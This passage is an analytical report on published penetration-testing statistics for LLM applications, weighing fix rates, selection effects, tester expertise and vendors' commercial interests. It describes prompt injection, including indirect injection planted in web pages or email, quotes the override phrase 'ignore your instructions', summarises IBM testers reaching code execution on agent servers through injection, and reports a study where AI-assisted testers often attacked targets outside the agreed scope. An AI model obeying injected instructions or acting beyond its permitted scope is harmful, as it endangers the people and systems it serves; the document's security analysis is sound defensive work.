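The 86% describes the typical organisation, while the other percentages pool all findings together, so they aren't comparable. Suppose nine clients have 10 serious findings each and fix 9 of them, while a tenth client has 60 and fixes 6. The typical client has fixed 90%, but the pooled rate is 87 out of 150, or 58%. Cobalt's 2025 data had the same pattern. SecurityCareers.help reports that over half of the organisations had fixed at least 90% of their serious findings, but the pooled rate was 69% because others had fixed very few. Comparing the LLM rate of 38.4% with the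 86% therefore overstates the gap, and the 77.3% for APIs is a better comparison.

Cobalt's 52% fix rate covers findings of every severity, according to the Cyentia Institute, and Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) describes it as the total for the five-year data set. Cobalt adds to the confusion in its press release, writing that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings but "only 52% are remediated within a 5-year time frame", as if both figures were about high-risk findings.

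### What counts as fixed, and how long it takes

According to Cobalt's *Findings*, the API of Cobalt's platform uses the code "valid_fix" for a repair that has passed a retest and "wont_fix" for an accepted risk. An analyst with the exported data could therefore tell the two apart.

Cobalt's 2025 LLM report suggests that accepted risks count as unresolved, because it describes organisations accepting the risk of leaving vulnerabilities "unresolved". But Cobalt also tells clients that a test closes once they have "resolved all findings", and a client can close a test by accepting some of them, which suggests that accepted risks count as resolved.

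Counting accepted risks differently could change the rates a good deal, but probably not enough to remove the gap. If Cyentia had counted them as resolved, 39% of serious LLM findings would have to be accepted risks for the LLM rate to match the API rate of 77.3%. If Cyentia had left them out of the calculation, the required share would be about 50%. Both calculations assume that clients accepted no API findings. If clients did accept some, the required shares would be higher.

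Unreported repairs may also lower the recorded fix rate for LLM findings. According to Cobalt's *Findings*, when a client has an application tested again, the testers recheck every earlier finding that is still open or accepted. This lets them find repairs that the client never submitted for a retest. LLM testing is newer, so fewer LLM applications have had a second test.

The times to resolve are harder to interpret because Cobalt uses MTTR for both the mean and the median. The 2025 LLM report calls the 19 days a mean. In *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, Cobalt's Joe Brinkley calls both the 19 and the 36 days medians. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) uses "mean" again. The Cyentia Institute, which did the calculations, describes the 2025 edition's times as medians, so the 19 days is almost certainly a median, and the 36 days probably is too.

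The time to resolve, whether mean or median, covers only the findings that clients fixed. The half-life also includes findings that are still open, so it can be much longer. In the 2025 edition, the median time to resolve a finding of any severity was 67 days, but the half-life was about 3.2 years, according to SecurityCareers.help. For serious findings, the median was 50 days and the half-life was 104 days.

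### Whether the fault lies in the supplier's model

Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, says in the 2026 press release that the low rate is "largely attributable to issues within LLM models themselves", which clients often can't fix. He told SC Media that a client has to replace the whole model with an updated version and so depends entirely on the supplier. Such dependence is common, as only 36% of respondents in Cobalt's 2025 survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners said their organisation hosts AI models internally.

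But depending on a supplier delays only the repair of flaws in the model, and many findings are outside the model. Ollmann himself told SC Media that many of them relate to "legacy vulnerabilities in the application" and to missing checks on input and output. In November 2026, Cobalt published a post titled "AI's Biggest Security Risks Are Increasingly Familiar Flaws".

SQL injection provides a rough test of Ollmann's explanation, because clients can fix it without help from a model supplier. It made up 19.4% of Cobalt's LLM findings in 2024. If testers rated four in five of these serious, SQL injection accounted for almost half of all serious LLM findings. If clients had fixed those flaws as often as serious API findings, the fix rate for serious LLM findings would have been about 37%, even if they had fixed nothing else. The actual rate was 21%.

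So clients probably left many SQL injections open too. This calculation is uncertain because the 19.4% is for 2024 alone, while the 21% covers tests from 2022 to early 2025, and because the SQL injections may come from only a few applications. Still, the models probably don't account for most of the unrepaired findings in the 2025 edition.

Cobalt's own advice to clients also points away from the supplier. The 2025 LLM report describes four cases with a recommended repair for each:

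| Case | Main repairs that Cobalt recommended |
|---|---|
| AI tutor that discussed unsuitable subjects | Stricter input checks, output filters, a better system prompt |
| Fraud detection system that revealed personal data | Access only to the data fields it needs, limits on what it may output |
| Fraud detection system that slowed down or stopped under many complex queries | A limit on the rate of requests, monitoring of unusual queries |
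| Financial analysis tool that went beyond its permitted data | Narrower permissions for its tools, a sandbox, redesigned interactions |

The client can make all of these changes in its own code and settings without waiting for a new model, though some may take a lot of work.

### Prompt injection and partial repairs

The argument that nobody can fully fix prompt injection also has support outside the testing firms. Brinkley writes that there is no "silver-bullet patch" because a filter would remove text that the model needs to interpret. OWASP and Bruce Schneier are similarly pessimistic.

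Cobalt's retest rule makes this a bigger problem for the resolution rate than it may be for security. Suppose an injection used to work every time, and the client adds a filter that stops it four times out of five. If attempts are independent, a tester who repeats the attack five times has a 67% chance of getting through at least once. If that happens, the finding goes back to Pending Fix, and the resolution rate is the same as if the client had done nothing, even though the attack now works much less often.

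The same could happen when a client limits the damage from an injection instead of preventing it. For example, a developer might remove the refund tool from a support assistant. An attacker could still use the original prompt to make the assistant say silly things, but could no longer obtain a refund. Whether the tester marks the finding as Fixed then depends on whether the finding was "the model obeys injected instructions" or "an attacker can obtain a refund".

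In the 2026 data, prompt injection made up 37.6% of LLM findings, and testers rated 34.4% of those injections serious, so injection accounted for about 40% of all serious LLM findings. If clients had fixed none of the serious injections and had fixed all other serious LLM findings at the API rate, the LLM fix rate would have been 46%, not far above the 38.4% that Cobalt reported. In this extreme case, unrepairable injections would explain about four-fifths of the gap between LLM and API fix rates.

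These explanations work much less well for the 2025 edition. Prompt injection made up only 11.5% of LLM findings in 2024. Even if testers had rated every prompt injection finding serious and clients had fixed none of them, fixing the other serious findings at the same rate as API findings would have produced an LLM fix rate of 48%, more than double the actual 21%.

The trend between the two editions also counts against this explanation. Prompt injection's share of LLM findings tripled, yet the resolution rate nearly doubled. If prompt injection were the main reason for the low rate, the rate should have fallen. Either something else improved, or clients can fix more injections than Brinkley's description suggests. Prompt injection probably holds the rate down now, but it can't have been the main cause when the rate was at its lowest.

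### A lack of standard repairs, or of urgency

Cobalt also argues that many organisations lack people who know how to repair LLM flaws. The four cases lend this some support. A developer can tell when a request limit is in place, but "stricter" input checks for a chatbot have no clear end point, and two competent developers could make quite different changes. Survey answers reported by SecurityCareers.help also lend some support: asked why findings get fixed, 36% of respondents named how critical the finding was and 21% named how easy it was to fix. The question covered all kinds of findings, though, so the answers don't show that LLM flaws are harder to repair. A lack of LLM expertise also wouldn't explain why a SQL injection flaw was left open.

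Serious LLM findings may also be fixed less often because of who orders the test. SecurityCareers.help suggests that web and API findings get fixed more often because the product and development teams that order those tests are motivated to repair the flaws. A central security team that orders an LLM test would have to persuade another department to do the work, whether the flaw was SQL injection or prompt injection. This explanation is a guess, because Cobalt's public summaries don't break down LLM tests by the department that ordered them.

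Cobalt also suggests that companies knowingly accept the risk in order to launch sooner. The 2025 LLM report argues that security teams come in late and have little time before the product ships. It also notes that rules for AI security were still taking shape in early 2025, so compliance gave companies less reason to fix problems than in other areas. In the survey, 36% of respondents said that demand for generative AI had outpaced their security team's ability to manage it. That is evidence of strain, but not necessarily of a decision to accept risk, because a strained team may also forget a finding. Ordinary web applications have launch dates too, so deadlines alone may not explain why LLM findings are fixed less often.

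The status of each finding on Cobalt's platform would help to distinguish these causes. A client that has decided to ship with a known flaw can mark it as Accepted Risk, while one that is waiting for a supplier or doesn't know what to do would more likely leave it at Pending Fix. A much higher share of accepted risks among serious LLM findings than among serious API findings would be good evidence for Cobalt's account. The 2025 LLM report argues for that account but doesn't give the share for either group.

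### The age of the findings

LLM findings can also have a lower resolution rate because they are newer. A flaw that a tester reported last week counts as unresolved even if the client fixes it tomorrow. The explanations above all assume instead that clients repair LLM findings more slowly or less completely than other findings.

Suppose that every finding has a half-life of 180 days. After t days, clients have fixed a share of

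1 − 2^(−t/180).

If clients fix 11% of findings within 30 days and 75% within a year, a group of findings that is half 30 days old and half a year old will have a fix rate of 43%. A group in which every finding is a year old will have a fix rate of 75%. The first group's rate is much lower because it includes newer findings, even though clients work equally fast in both cases.

A fast-growing type of test always has a large proportion of new findings. If the number of new findings doubles every D days and the half-life is h, the share that clients have fixed at any moment is D/(D + h). With a half-life of 180 days, growth alone has these effects:

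| Growth in the number of findings | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| None, over five years | 86% |
| Doubles every year | 67% |
| Doubles every six months | 50% |
| Doubles every three months | 34% |

LLM tests have grown faster than web or API tests, so their findings are newer on average and have had less time to be fixed. This must explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Serious findings across all of Cobalt's tests had a half-life of 104 days in the 2025 edition. With that half-life, if LLM findings doubled every year, 78% would be resolved, compared with 92% for a type of test that had not grown in five years. That 14-point difference is much smaller than the actual gap between LLM and API tests, which was 54 points in the 2025 edition and 39 in the 2026 edition.

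The number of LLM findings would have had to double every 28 days for their age alone to lower the fix rate to 21%. That is several thousandfold growth a year, which is impossible for a service Cobalt has sold since 2022.

The formula assumes that clients fix flaws at a steady pace and eventually fix them all. Real clients fix many flaws early and then lose interest, as the 3.2-year half-life for all findings shows. If most fixes happen in the first few months, the age of the older findings hardly matters, and growth has an even smaller effect.

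### Whether slower repairs mean harder problems

The time to resolve serious LLM findings rose from 19 to 36 days, while the resolution rate also rose. Brinkley calls this a paradox and attributes it to teams taking on harder fixes. He writes that teams fixed only "the low-hanging fruit" in 2025, then moved on in 2026 to flaws that require new architecture, coordination with vendors or retrained models.

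This could be true, but Brinkley doesn't show that the later repairs were harder. He doesn't break down the repairs by type of flaw or by the work they took. According to Cobalt, the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, so at 36 days, LLM repairs have gone from unusually fast to about average. If many of them involved retraining a model or waiting for a vendor, they would probably take longer than ordinary repairs.

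Longer follow-up would raise both the resolution rate and the median time to resolve, even if clients did nothing differently and took on no harder repairs. A repair that takes 200 days can't appear in the data for a finding that is only 90 days old, but a year later it can, and it then adds to both figures. In the example with the 180-day half-life, the resolution rate rises from 43% when half of the findings are 30 days old to 75% when all are a year old, and the median time to resolve rises from 101 to 123 days.

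Cobalt's figures fit this pattern well. In the growth model, the median time to resolve equals the half-life multiplied by the share fixed. Dividing the median by the share fixed gives a half-life of 90 days for the 2025 edition (19 days / 0.21) and 94 days for the 2026 edition (36 days / 0.384). On this model, clients fixed LLM flaws at almost the same speed in both editions, and the only change was that the findings in the 2026 edition were older.

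However, the model again works only if the number of findings grew impossibly fast, doubling every 24 days in the 2025 edition and every 58 days in the 2026 edition. If it had doubled once a year, 93% of the findings in the 2026 data would have been more than 36 days old, and 71% more than 180 days old. Clients would have left most of the open findings unfixed for months. So longer follow-up probably explains some of the rise in both figures, but clients must also fix a large group of serious LLM findings very late or never.

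Fixing a few flaws quickly and leaving the rest also happens outside LLM applications. SecurityCareers.help reports that, in the 2025 edition, hospitality companies took only 20 days to resolve their serious findings but had one of the lowest resolution rates of any industry. Those findings came from all kinds of tests, so unpatchable models are unlikely to explain the low rate.

Differences in follow-up time could also exaggerate an encouraging trend in Cobalt's data. According to the Cyentia Institute and Cobalt, clients took a median of 112 days to fix a serious finding in 2017, but only 37 days in 2024. The data end in early 2025. If the years refer to when testers reported the findings, the data could include repairs that took up to seven years for 2017 findings, but only little more than a year for 2024 findings.

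The half-life avoids most of this problem. Cyentia estimates it with survival analysis. For each day after the report, it takes the findings that are still open and old enough to have reached that day, and calculates the share that clients fixed that day. It combines these daily shares into a curve showing the share of findings still open, and the half-life is the time at which the curve falls to 50%. A still-open finding reported 30 days ago contributes to the first 30 days of the curve and then drops out, so it doesn't count as a failure to repair.

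An LLM half-life would therefore be much more informative than another resolution rate. According to the Cyentia Institute, the full 2026 edition breaks half-lives down by type of test. Cobalt promotes figures for organisations across all types of test, which are 10 days for the best tenth and 249 days for the worst. If the LLM half-life were close to that for APIs, age would explain most of the gap. If it were several times as long, or if the share of LLM findings still open never fell to 50%, clients would be neglecting them.

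### BreachLock's much lower rates

BreachLock's clients had fixed only 4.3% of all findings and 5.3% of critical ones, according to its report for 2026. Cobalt's clients had fixed 52% of all findings. BreachLock's rates cover all types of test, so they don't show whether AI findings are fixed more or less often than others.

Across all severities, the firms' fix rates differ largely because they count different things as findings. BreachLock's long lists include informational findings, which clients have little reason to fix. If clients fix 4.3% of the 107 findings in BreachLock's average test, they fix between four and five per test. Cobalt's median test has six findings, and at a 52% fix rate, clients fix about three. BreachLock's clients may fix as many flaws per test as Cobalt's do, or more.

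That can't explain the 5.3% fix rate for critical findings, which no client would regard as trivial. BreachLock's findings are also younger, because its data cover only twelve months of tests, but this has a limited effect. If the tests were spread evenly over the year and clients fixed critical flaws with the 104-day half-life of Cobalt's serious findings, they would have fixed about 62% by the end of the year. A fix rate of 5.3% would require a half-life of about six years.

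Many of BreachLock's clients probably fix critical flaws without recording the fixes on the platform, because it is hard to believe that companies pay for a test and then leave almost every critical flaw open for years. Sehgal, BreachLock's founder, still treats the figure as a measure of the gap between finding flaws and fixing them.

Missing records could lower Cobalt's LLM rate in the same way, though surely by less. Developers of LLM applications often replace the model or rewrite the system prompt for reasons unrelated to security, so an injection that a tester reported in March may no longer work in June. Unless someone asks for a retest, it stays recorded as a serious flaw that the client hasn't fixed.

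## Which clients are tested and what testers can find

Testing firms see only the applications that clients pay them to test. Blaze Information Security's *Annual Penetration Testing Review 2025* (2026), which covers 660 tests for 145 clients, lists as a limitation that its findings "reflect what clients chose to test". This distorts the comparison between LLM and web applications only if clients choose differently for the two. If companies submitted the riskiest tenth of each, both rates would be too high, but the ratio between them might still be about right.

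### Who buys a test

Companies that care about security are probably more likely to pay for a test, which should make the published rates lower than the rates for all LLM applications. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents said their organisation regularly assesses the security of its generative AI products. The other third may well have weaker applications that no tester sees. Some of the 66% may do the assessments themselves, so the share that pays an outside firm could be much lower.

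Cobalt has also reversed the 66% figure. In a heading in its 2025 LLM report, it writes that "only one-third" of respondents regularly test their AI, but the text below gives one-third as the share that doesn't. Cobalt's press release *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, about a later survey of 150 senior security leaders, also gives the share that tests regularly as only one-third. Either the two groups of respondents are very different or Cobalt repeated the mistake.

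Some evidence suggests that careful buyers don't much lower the share of Cobalt's findings that are serious. The Cyentia Institute compared nearly 3,000 organisations and found that those that fix serious findings quickly have about the same share of serious findings to begin with as those that fix them slowly. But a careful company could have fewer flaws of every severity, which would leave the share unchanged and still make each test less likely to produce a severe finding. Careful buyers could therefore lower CyberCX's rate of tests with a severe finding without affecting Cobalt's share.

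Inexperienced developers have the opposite effect. According to the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* summary, CyberCX has tested or reviewed many systems "built primarily by AI", often for organisations that had never developed software in-house. Liam O'Shannessy of CyberCX says clients are also replacing rented software with their own, partly because AI makes it quick to build. He asks where the security of these replacements will come from, since the vendors had invested heavily in securing their software.

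This doesn't necessarily describe LLM applications, because a system that an AI wrote need not contain a model. A company might use a coding assistant to build an ordinary booking site, and CyberCX would presumably count the test as a web test. Such clients would raise the web rate and narrow the gap between AI and web tests. They would widen the gap only if they were more common among buyers of AI tests, and CyberCX doesn't publish how often clients who build with AI also buy AI tests.

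### Which application they submit, and when

A client with money for one LLM test will probably submit the application that can do the most damage, which raises the reported rate of severe flaws. Suppose a company has ten LLM applications, two of which can read customer records or make payments. If a test would find a severe flaw in those two 80% of the time and in the others 20% of the time, the average for all ten is 32%. If companies like this one each submit one of their two risky applications, the testing firm will report 80%.

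Clients probably have less choice about which web applications they test than about which LLM applications. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 40% of organisations tested mainly for compliance, so an auditor or a customer's contract often determines which systems they submit, including ones nobody is worried about. Few such requirements covered AI when most of the published LLM tests took place. LLM tests are therefore more likely to cover applications that someone was worried about, which probably widens the gap.

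Testing before launch also makes the rate of flaws in test reports higher than the rate in applications that reach users. For example, Kroll is testing the retailer's chatbot, which links to the company's customer management system, before it launches. Any flaw that Kroll finds and the retailer fixes by then will count in Kroll's statistics but never affect a customer.

The low resolution rate limits this effect. Even if all of Cobalt's LLM tests and every recorded repair took place before launch, about 62% of the serious flaws found would still reach users. A test before launch can also miss flaws. For example, if the developers haven't yet connected the chatbot to customer records, a tester can't show that a prompt injection exposes those records.

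### First tests and repeat tests

Many web applications have had annual penetration tests for years, and their owners have fixed some of the serious flaws those tests found. Most LLM applications are so new that they are probably on their first test. A fair comparison would use first tests of new web applications, but Cobalt, CyberCX, BreachLock and Kroll don't publish separate rates for first and repeat tests.

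Such rates would be hard to collect. In Cobalt's survey of 150 leaders, 28% named the rotation of testing firms as a top challenge. When a firm tests an application for the first time, competitors may already have tested it five times, so the firm would have to ask the client about earlier tests.

Cobalt's fix rates give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In the 2025 edition, clients had fixed 69% of serious findings and 48% of all findings, which implies about 45% of the lesser ones. If a first test produced 100 findings, 20 of them serious, and the client fixed them at these rates before the next test, about 6 serious findings and 44 lesser ones would remain. The serious share would fall from 20% to 12%.

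New code brings new flaws, which push the share back up. If the new flaws have the same mix as the old ones, the ratio of serious to lesser findings eventually settles at

(ratio in the first test) × 0.45 / 0.69,

however much new code the developers write. A serious share of 20% in the first test would settle at 14%. In reverse, a share of 12% in regularly tested software corresponds to about 17% in first tests. The first-test effect would then explain about a quarter of Cobalt's gap between 12% and 32%.

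Repairs may not lower the share of serious findings in later tests. Wade Baker, a co-founder of the Cyentia Institute, writes in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* that clients fix only about half of all serious findings, a proportion that has been steady over time. If so, they fix serious findings about as often as lesser ones, and repeat tests would produce fewer findings but the same serious share. In Cyentia's comparison of leaders and laggards, the organisations that repair fastest don't have a lower serious share, as they should if repairs reduced it.

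The effect on CyberCX's figures could be larger, because every severe flaw a client repairs makes the next test less likely to find one. Suppose first tests of web applications produce a severe finding as often as AI tests do, 50% of the time. If a fifth of CyberCX's web tests were first tests, repeat tests would need a rate of 20% to give the overall 26%, which is possible. If half were first tests, repeat tests would need a rate of only 2%, which is hard to believe when clients leave so many flaws open. The first-test effect could therefore explain CyberCX's whole gap only if first tests are a small minority of its web tests.

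Yearly testing also doesn't guarantee that old flaws disappear. AppSec Labs' *What 890 security engagements actually find* covers work for 167 clients between 2021 and 2026, or about five engagements each. Clients asked the firm to check a repair for only 41% of critical findings, although the check was free. The first repair had worked in 42% of the cases it checked. Many clients must therefore start their next test with old flaws still in place, including some they believe they have fixed.

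Blaze Information Security's breakdown by industry is the closest published substitute for a comparison of first and repeat tests. Among the three industries with the most tests, the share of high and critical findings is lower in those whose clients order more tests.

| Industry | Clients | Tests per client in 2025 | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce and retail | 9 | 27 | 9.1% |
| Finance | 34 | 5 | 11.9% |
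| Technology and software | 70 | 2 | 14.3% |

The first-test effect could explain this, but so could other factors. The retail clients are mostly large companies, and many of their tests covered different applications rather than the same one again. API tests made up 31% of the retail tests, and only 3.9% of findings from Blaze's API tests were serious. The pattern also doesn't hold in smaller industries. Transport clients ordered about two tests each, but only 9.6% of their findings were serious. Blaze groups LLM tests with source code reviews and other specialised work, so its data don't show how LLM applications compare.

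Testers' habits can strengthen the first-test effect on the serious share. Joe Sullivan of TrustedSec explains in *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?* (2025) that consultants who find nothing critical or high in a web application may still report low-severity issues and departures from best practice. Testing a well-maintained website can therefore lower a firm's serious share. A test without any findings, like 234 of AppSec Labs' 890 engagements, does not affect the share.

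### Testers who are new to language models

A tester with little experience of language models will probably miss some flaws. It is easy to think of typing "ignore your instructions" into a chat window, but it takes more experience to plant an instruction in a web page or email that the application will read later (indirect prompt injection), or to work out which tools the model can call and what harmful values it might pass to them. Kroll considers indirect injection a particular threat because the victim doesn't have to do anything risky. The flaws a beginner misses are therefore often serious, and missing them lowers both the number of findings and the proportion that are serious.

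Inexperienced testers can also raise the share of findings rated serious. A tester who has just learned to jailbreak a chatbot may be impressed by the result and rate it high, even if the chatbot has no tools and no access to private data. Severity ratings vary a good deal even for familiar flaws, and a colleague's review may not correct them. At AppSec Labs, a second consultant reviews each finding before the client sees it. These reviewers sent back one in four of 3,802 findings but left 98% of severity ratings unchanged. Either the original ratings were very good or the reviewers mostly looked at the evidence and the wording.

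Specialists in model behaviour, by contrast, may not look for conventional flaws. A team at IBM tested two proprietary AI agent products in 2025 and ran its own code on the servers behind both (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*). The team got into one of them through prompt injection, so a tester who knew only about servers might never have got in. Weak restrictions on commands and poor isolation of the server then let the team go much further, whereas a tester who knew only about prompts might have stopped after making the agent misbehave and reported a medium-severity finding.

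Missing access control was the largest class of serious finding at AppSec Labs, with 173 cases against 128 for cross-site scripting. It is also especially easy to overlook because, according to the firm, the request in such an attack looks completely normal. A logged-in user asks for record 1,041 instead of record 1,040, and the server sends it because nobody wrote a permission check. To recognise the flaw, a tester has to know who may see which record, and skill with prompts doesn't help with that.

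Individual testers also gain experience slowly. Rapid7, a security company, estimated in 2020 that even the busiest penetration testers do fewer than 25 tests a year. Kroll has more than 30 consultants for AI testing and did about 100 assessments in 2025, which averages about three or four per consultant if one worked on each assessment, or about seven if two did. Cobalt had more than 450 testers in 2025, some of whom contribute to OWASP's generative AI projects, but in 2024 only just over 30 had solid experience with language models.

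In Cobalt's survey of 150 leaders, 23% named testers' lack of expertise as a top challenge, and 37% said a need for AI-specific expertise would motivate them to change firms. One in five said test reports lacked the depth they needed to understand the risk. In a separate survey of about 450 professionals for Cobalt's 2026 report, 60% said they needed stronger LLM testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*. Cobalt sells AI testing expertise and chose the questions, but the complaints are plausible given how few LLM tests most testers can have done.

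### How much results differ between testers

The best controlled evidence on how testers differ comes from a test of an ordinary computer network, not an LLM application. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to test the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each professional to work at least ten hours and checked every finding.

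The professionals each reported between 3 and 13 valid findings. The average was about seven, a seventh of the 49 different flaws they found together. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people. The network was far larger than a typical LLM application, which gave the testers more room to go in different directions, so their findings would probably vary less on a single chatbot.

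The severity of the findings varied too. Lin and colleagues gave 8 points for a critical finding, 5 for a high one, 3 for a medium one and fewer for the rest. Two of the professionals had 13 valid findings each on the same network, but one scored 44 points for severity, an average a little above medium, and the other scored 64, an average of about high.

CyberCX's measure, the rate of tests with a severe finding, would not have shown any of these differences. All ten testers found at least one critical flaw, so the rate would have been 100% whoever did the work. Variation between testers has more effect on the share and number of findings, especially when the sample is small. If Cobalt's LLM figures come from fewer than 70 tests, a handful of testers could noticeably affect them.

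People also differ widely in how well they attack language models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public website with security challenges. In the 30 challenges they studied, users tried to make a protected model reveal a secret, misuse a connected system or do something else that its instructions forbade. About 41% of the users solved none of them. Many of these users were presumably beginners who gave up quickly, since the median user made only 18 attempts. Paid testers should therefore do much better, but whether a model appears secure can evidently depend on who tests it.

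### What automated tools change

Crucible users who automated at least part of an attack solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6%. Mulla and colleagues didn't assign the methods at random. People who can write a script probably know more about security, and people determined to solve a challenge are more likely to write one. The researchers also had to infer who had used automation, based on the timing and content of the messages. The advantage of automation could therefore be smaller than the measured gap of 22 percentage points.

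Automation should help most when an attack rarely works. In the hardest challenge, 0.03% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an even chance of success would take about 2,300 of them, which a script could easily make but a person with a few days realistically could not. But successful manual attacks were often faster than automated ones, and manual attacks did better on some challenges that required creativity.

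These results also suggest that better tools are not the main reason prompt injection's share of Cobalt's LLM findings tripled. To explain that increase, they would have had to raise detection four- to fivefold, but on Crucible, automation was associated with a success rate only about 1.5 times as high.

Different tools can also give different results for the same model. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners (2024)* compares four free scanners, which send attacks to a model and evaluate its answers. Garak has more than 20 attacks, each with its own test of success, and looks for particular strings in the answers. Giskard has nine such attacks and, like PyRIT, can use another language model to evaluate the answers. A firm that switched scanners could therefore report more or fewer prompt injections in an unchanged application.

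Even one tool can give different results from run to run. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. The server ran three conventional services and no LLM application. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Failures at the model's provider cut short 39 of Claude's runs. With a success rate of 56%, two runs would disagree about half the time. All four models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a single automated test that finds nothing is still weak evidence of security.

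Many testers now work with such tools. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95% had used tools based on language models in their tests during the past year. The researchers then ran an experiment with 40 participants, paired by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI coding agent. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network, which again was not an LLM application, and experts rated all the findings on the same scale.

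| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per person | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Average high or critical findings | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Average lesser findings | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Serious share | 73.2% | 61.4% |
| People with findings inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| People who attacked something outside the agreed scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had more findings than the person without it, but the highest score went to someone without AI. The participants without AI also found 16 flaws that nobody with AI found, 11 of them high or critical. Yu and colleagues also let the same agent work alone. It produced 22 findings, more than the average person in either group, but never got into the internal network. Adding a person therefore changed the kind of flaws found as well as the number.

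Testers using AI found more than twice as many serious flaws, but the serious share was lower because the number of lesser findings grew even faster. If AI had the same effect on Cobalt's tests, a serious share of 12% would fall to about 7% with no change in the software. AI use could also distort the comparison between LLM and web tests. If both had a serious share of 12% when tested without AI, but only the web testers used it, Cobalt would report 12% for LLM applications and about 7% for web applications.

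The effect on CyberCX's measure should be the opposite, since a tester who is better at finding severe flaws is more likely to find at least one. O'Shannessy says that CyberCX's testers already use AI in much of their work, from identifying and exploiting flaws to writing reports. If they began to do so between 2023 and 2025, they should have found severe flaws in a larger share of their web tests. That share instead fell from 27.5% to 24.3%, so the web applications that CyberCX tests may have become more secure by a wider margin than the published figures suggest.

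## The commercial interests of the firms that publish the figures

Cobalt, CyberCX, BreachLock and Kroll all sell penetration tests of AI applications, so each gains when readers conclude from its figures that such applications need specialised testing. Cobalt and BreachLock promote their services in the same documents as their statistics. Cobalt advises readers of its 2025 LLM report to partner with an outside expert in offensive security, then uses the closing page to describe its own testers, methods and platform. BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report 2026* (2026) tells clients not to put any AI agent into production without "a dedicated AI penetration test", and its conclusion ends with an invitation to schedule a demo. A banner offering 40% off an AI test appears above Cobalt's *State of Pentesting 2025* (2025), a post in which the firm's head of product marketing, Anne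 Nielsen, answers questions about the findings.

Both firms also sell web and API tests, so they gain most if clients buy an AI test as well as those. Cobalt argues that a company "misses the attack surface entirely" if it includes AI testing in its existing web or API tests, and BreachLock makes a similar claim. Cobalt's own data contradict "entirely", since 29% of its LLM findings in 2024 were of two kinds that web testers routinely look for.

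A firm's commercial interests can affect which figures it publishes, how it presents them and how its testers rate findings, though having such interests doesn't make a figure wrong. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### Which figures the firms publish

Many firms sell penetration tests of LLM applications, but only a few publish aggregate results. A firm that found its clients' AI applications no worse than their websites would have little reason to publish that finding, so the published gaps between the two are probably larger than the average gap across all firms.

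If firms publish only when their results are striking, luck alone could produce a gap between AI and web tests, but not a very large one. Suppose that ten firms each run 40 AI tests, and that 26% of both AI and web tests produce a severe finding. The highest AI rate among the ten firms would be about 37% on average. If only that firm published, readers would see an 11-point gap where none exists, which is less than half of CyberCX's 24-point gap between 26% and 50%. A firm with unusually risky AI clients would also be more likely to publish, and its gap could be real and as large as CyberCX's without being typical.

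Firms also choose what to leave out. In its 2025 LLM report, Cobalt gives a total of over 16,000 tests, "including a specific subset of LLM application tests", but doesn't give the size of the subset. If there were only hundreds of LLM findings, publishing that number would make the 32% look less reliable. Cobalt also draws conclusions about the education industry from its survey without giving the number of respondents from that industry. The four percentages it reports for this group are 33%, 67%, 100% and 100%, which could have come from as few as three people.

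The choice of whom to survey can also matter. Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a survey of 198 testers, all from Cobalt's own network, about Cobalt's kind of service and its main competitor, bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report. An outside company ran the survey anonymously, and half of the respondents also work for bug bounty programmes, but Cobalt would have had little reason to publicise the opposite result.

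Cobalt reported that SQL injection was the most common finding in its LLM tests, which weakens the case for a specialised test. It included this finding in the summary of the LLM report, in a post by its technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, and in its *CISO Perspectives Report 2025* (2025), written for heads of security. But it left the finding out of both of its 2025 press releases about these data. In the April release, Cobalt named prompt injection, model manipulation and data leakage as the risks.

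### Errors in Cobalt's publicity

The Cyentia Institute's summaries make it possible to check Cobalt's publicity against the analysis behind it. Several statements don't match.

| Where | Cobalt's statement | Correct version | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, April 2025, and CISO report | 32% of LLM tests had serious vulnerabilities | 32% of findings were serious | Probably understates the share of tests |
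| Headline of the same release | 21% of generative AI flaws resolved | 21% of serious LLM findings resolved | Understates the gap with other tests |
| LLM report, 2025 | Serious LLM vulnerabilities by industry, 8% to 19.5% | Serious findings from all types of test | Makes LLM rates look too low |
| AI and Pentesting Pulse Report page, 2026 | Two serious AI flaws left open for each one fixed | 1.6 left open for each one fixed | Overstates the backlog |
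| Same page | 12% of findings are high risk "across every other asset class" | 12% across all tests combined, including LLM tests | Almost none |
| Same page | Some organisations fix critical AI findings "4.5x faster" | They are 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days | Overstates the benefit of a continuous testing programme |

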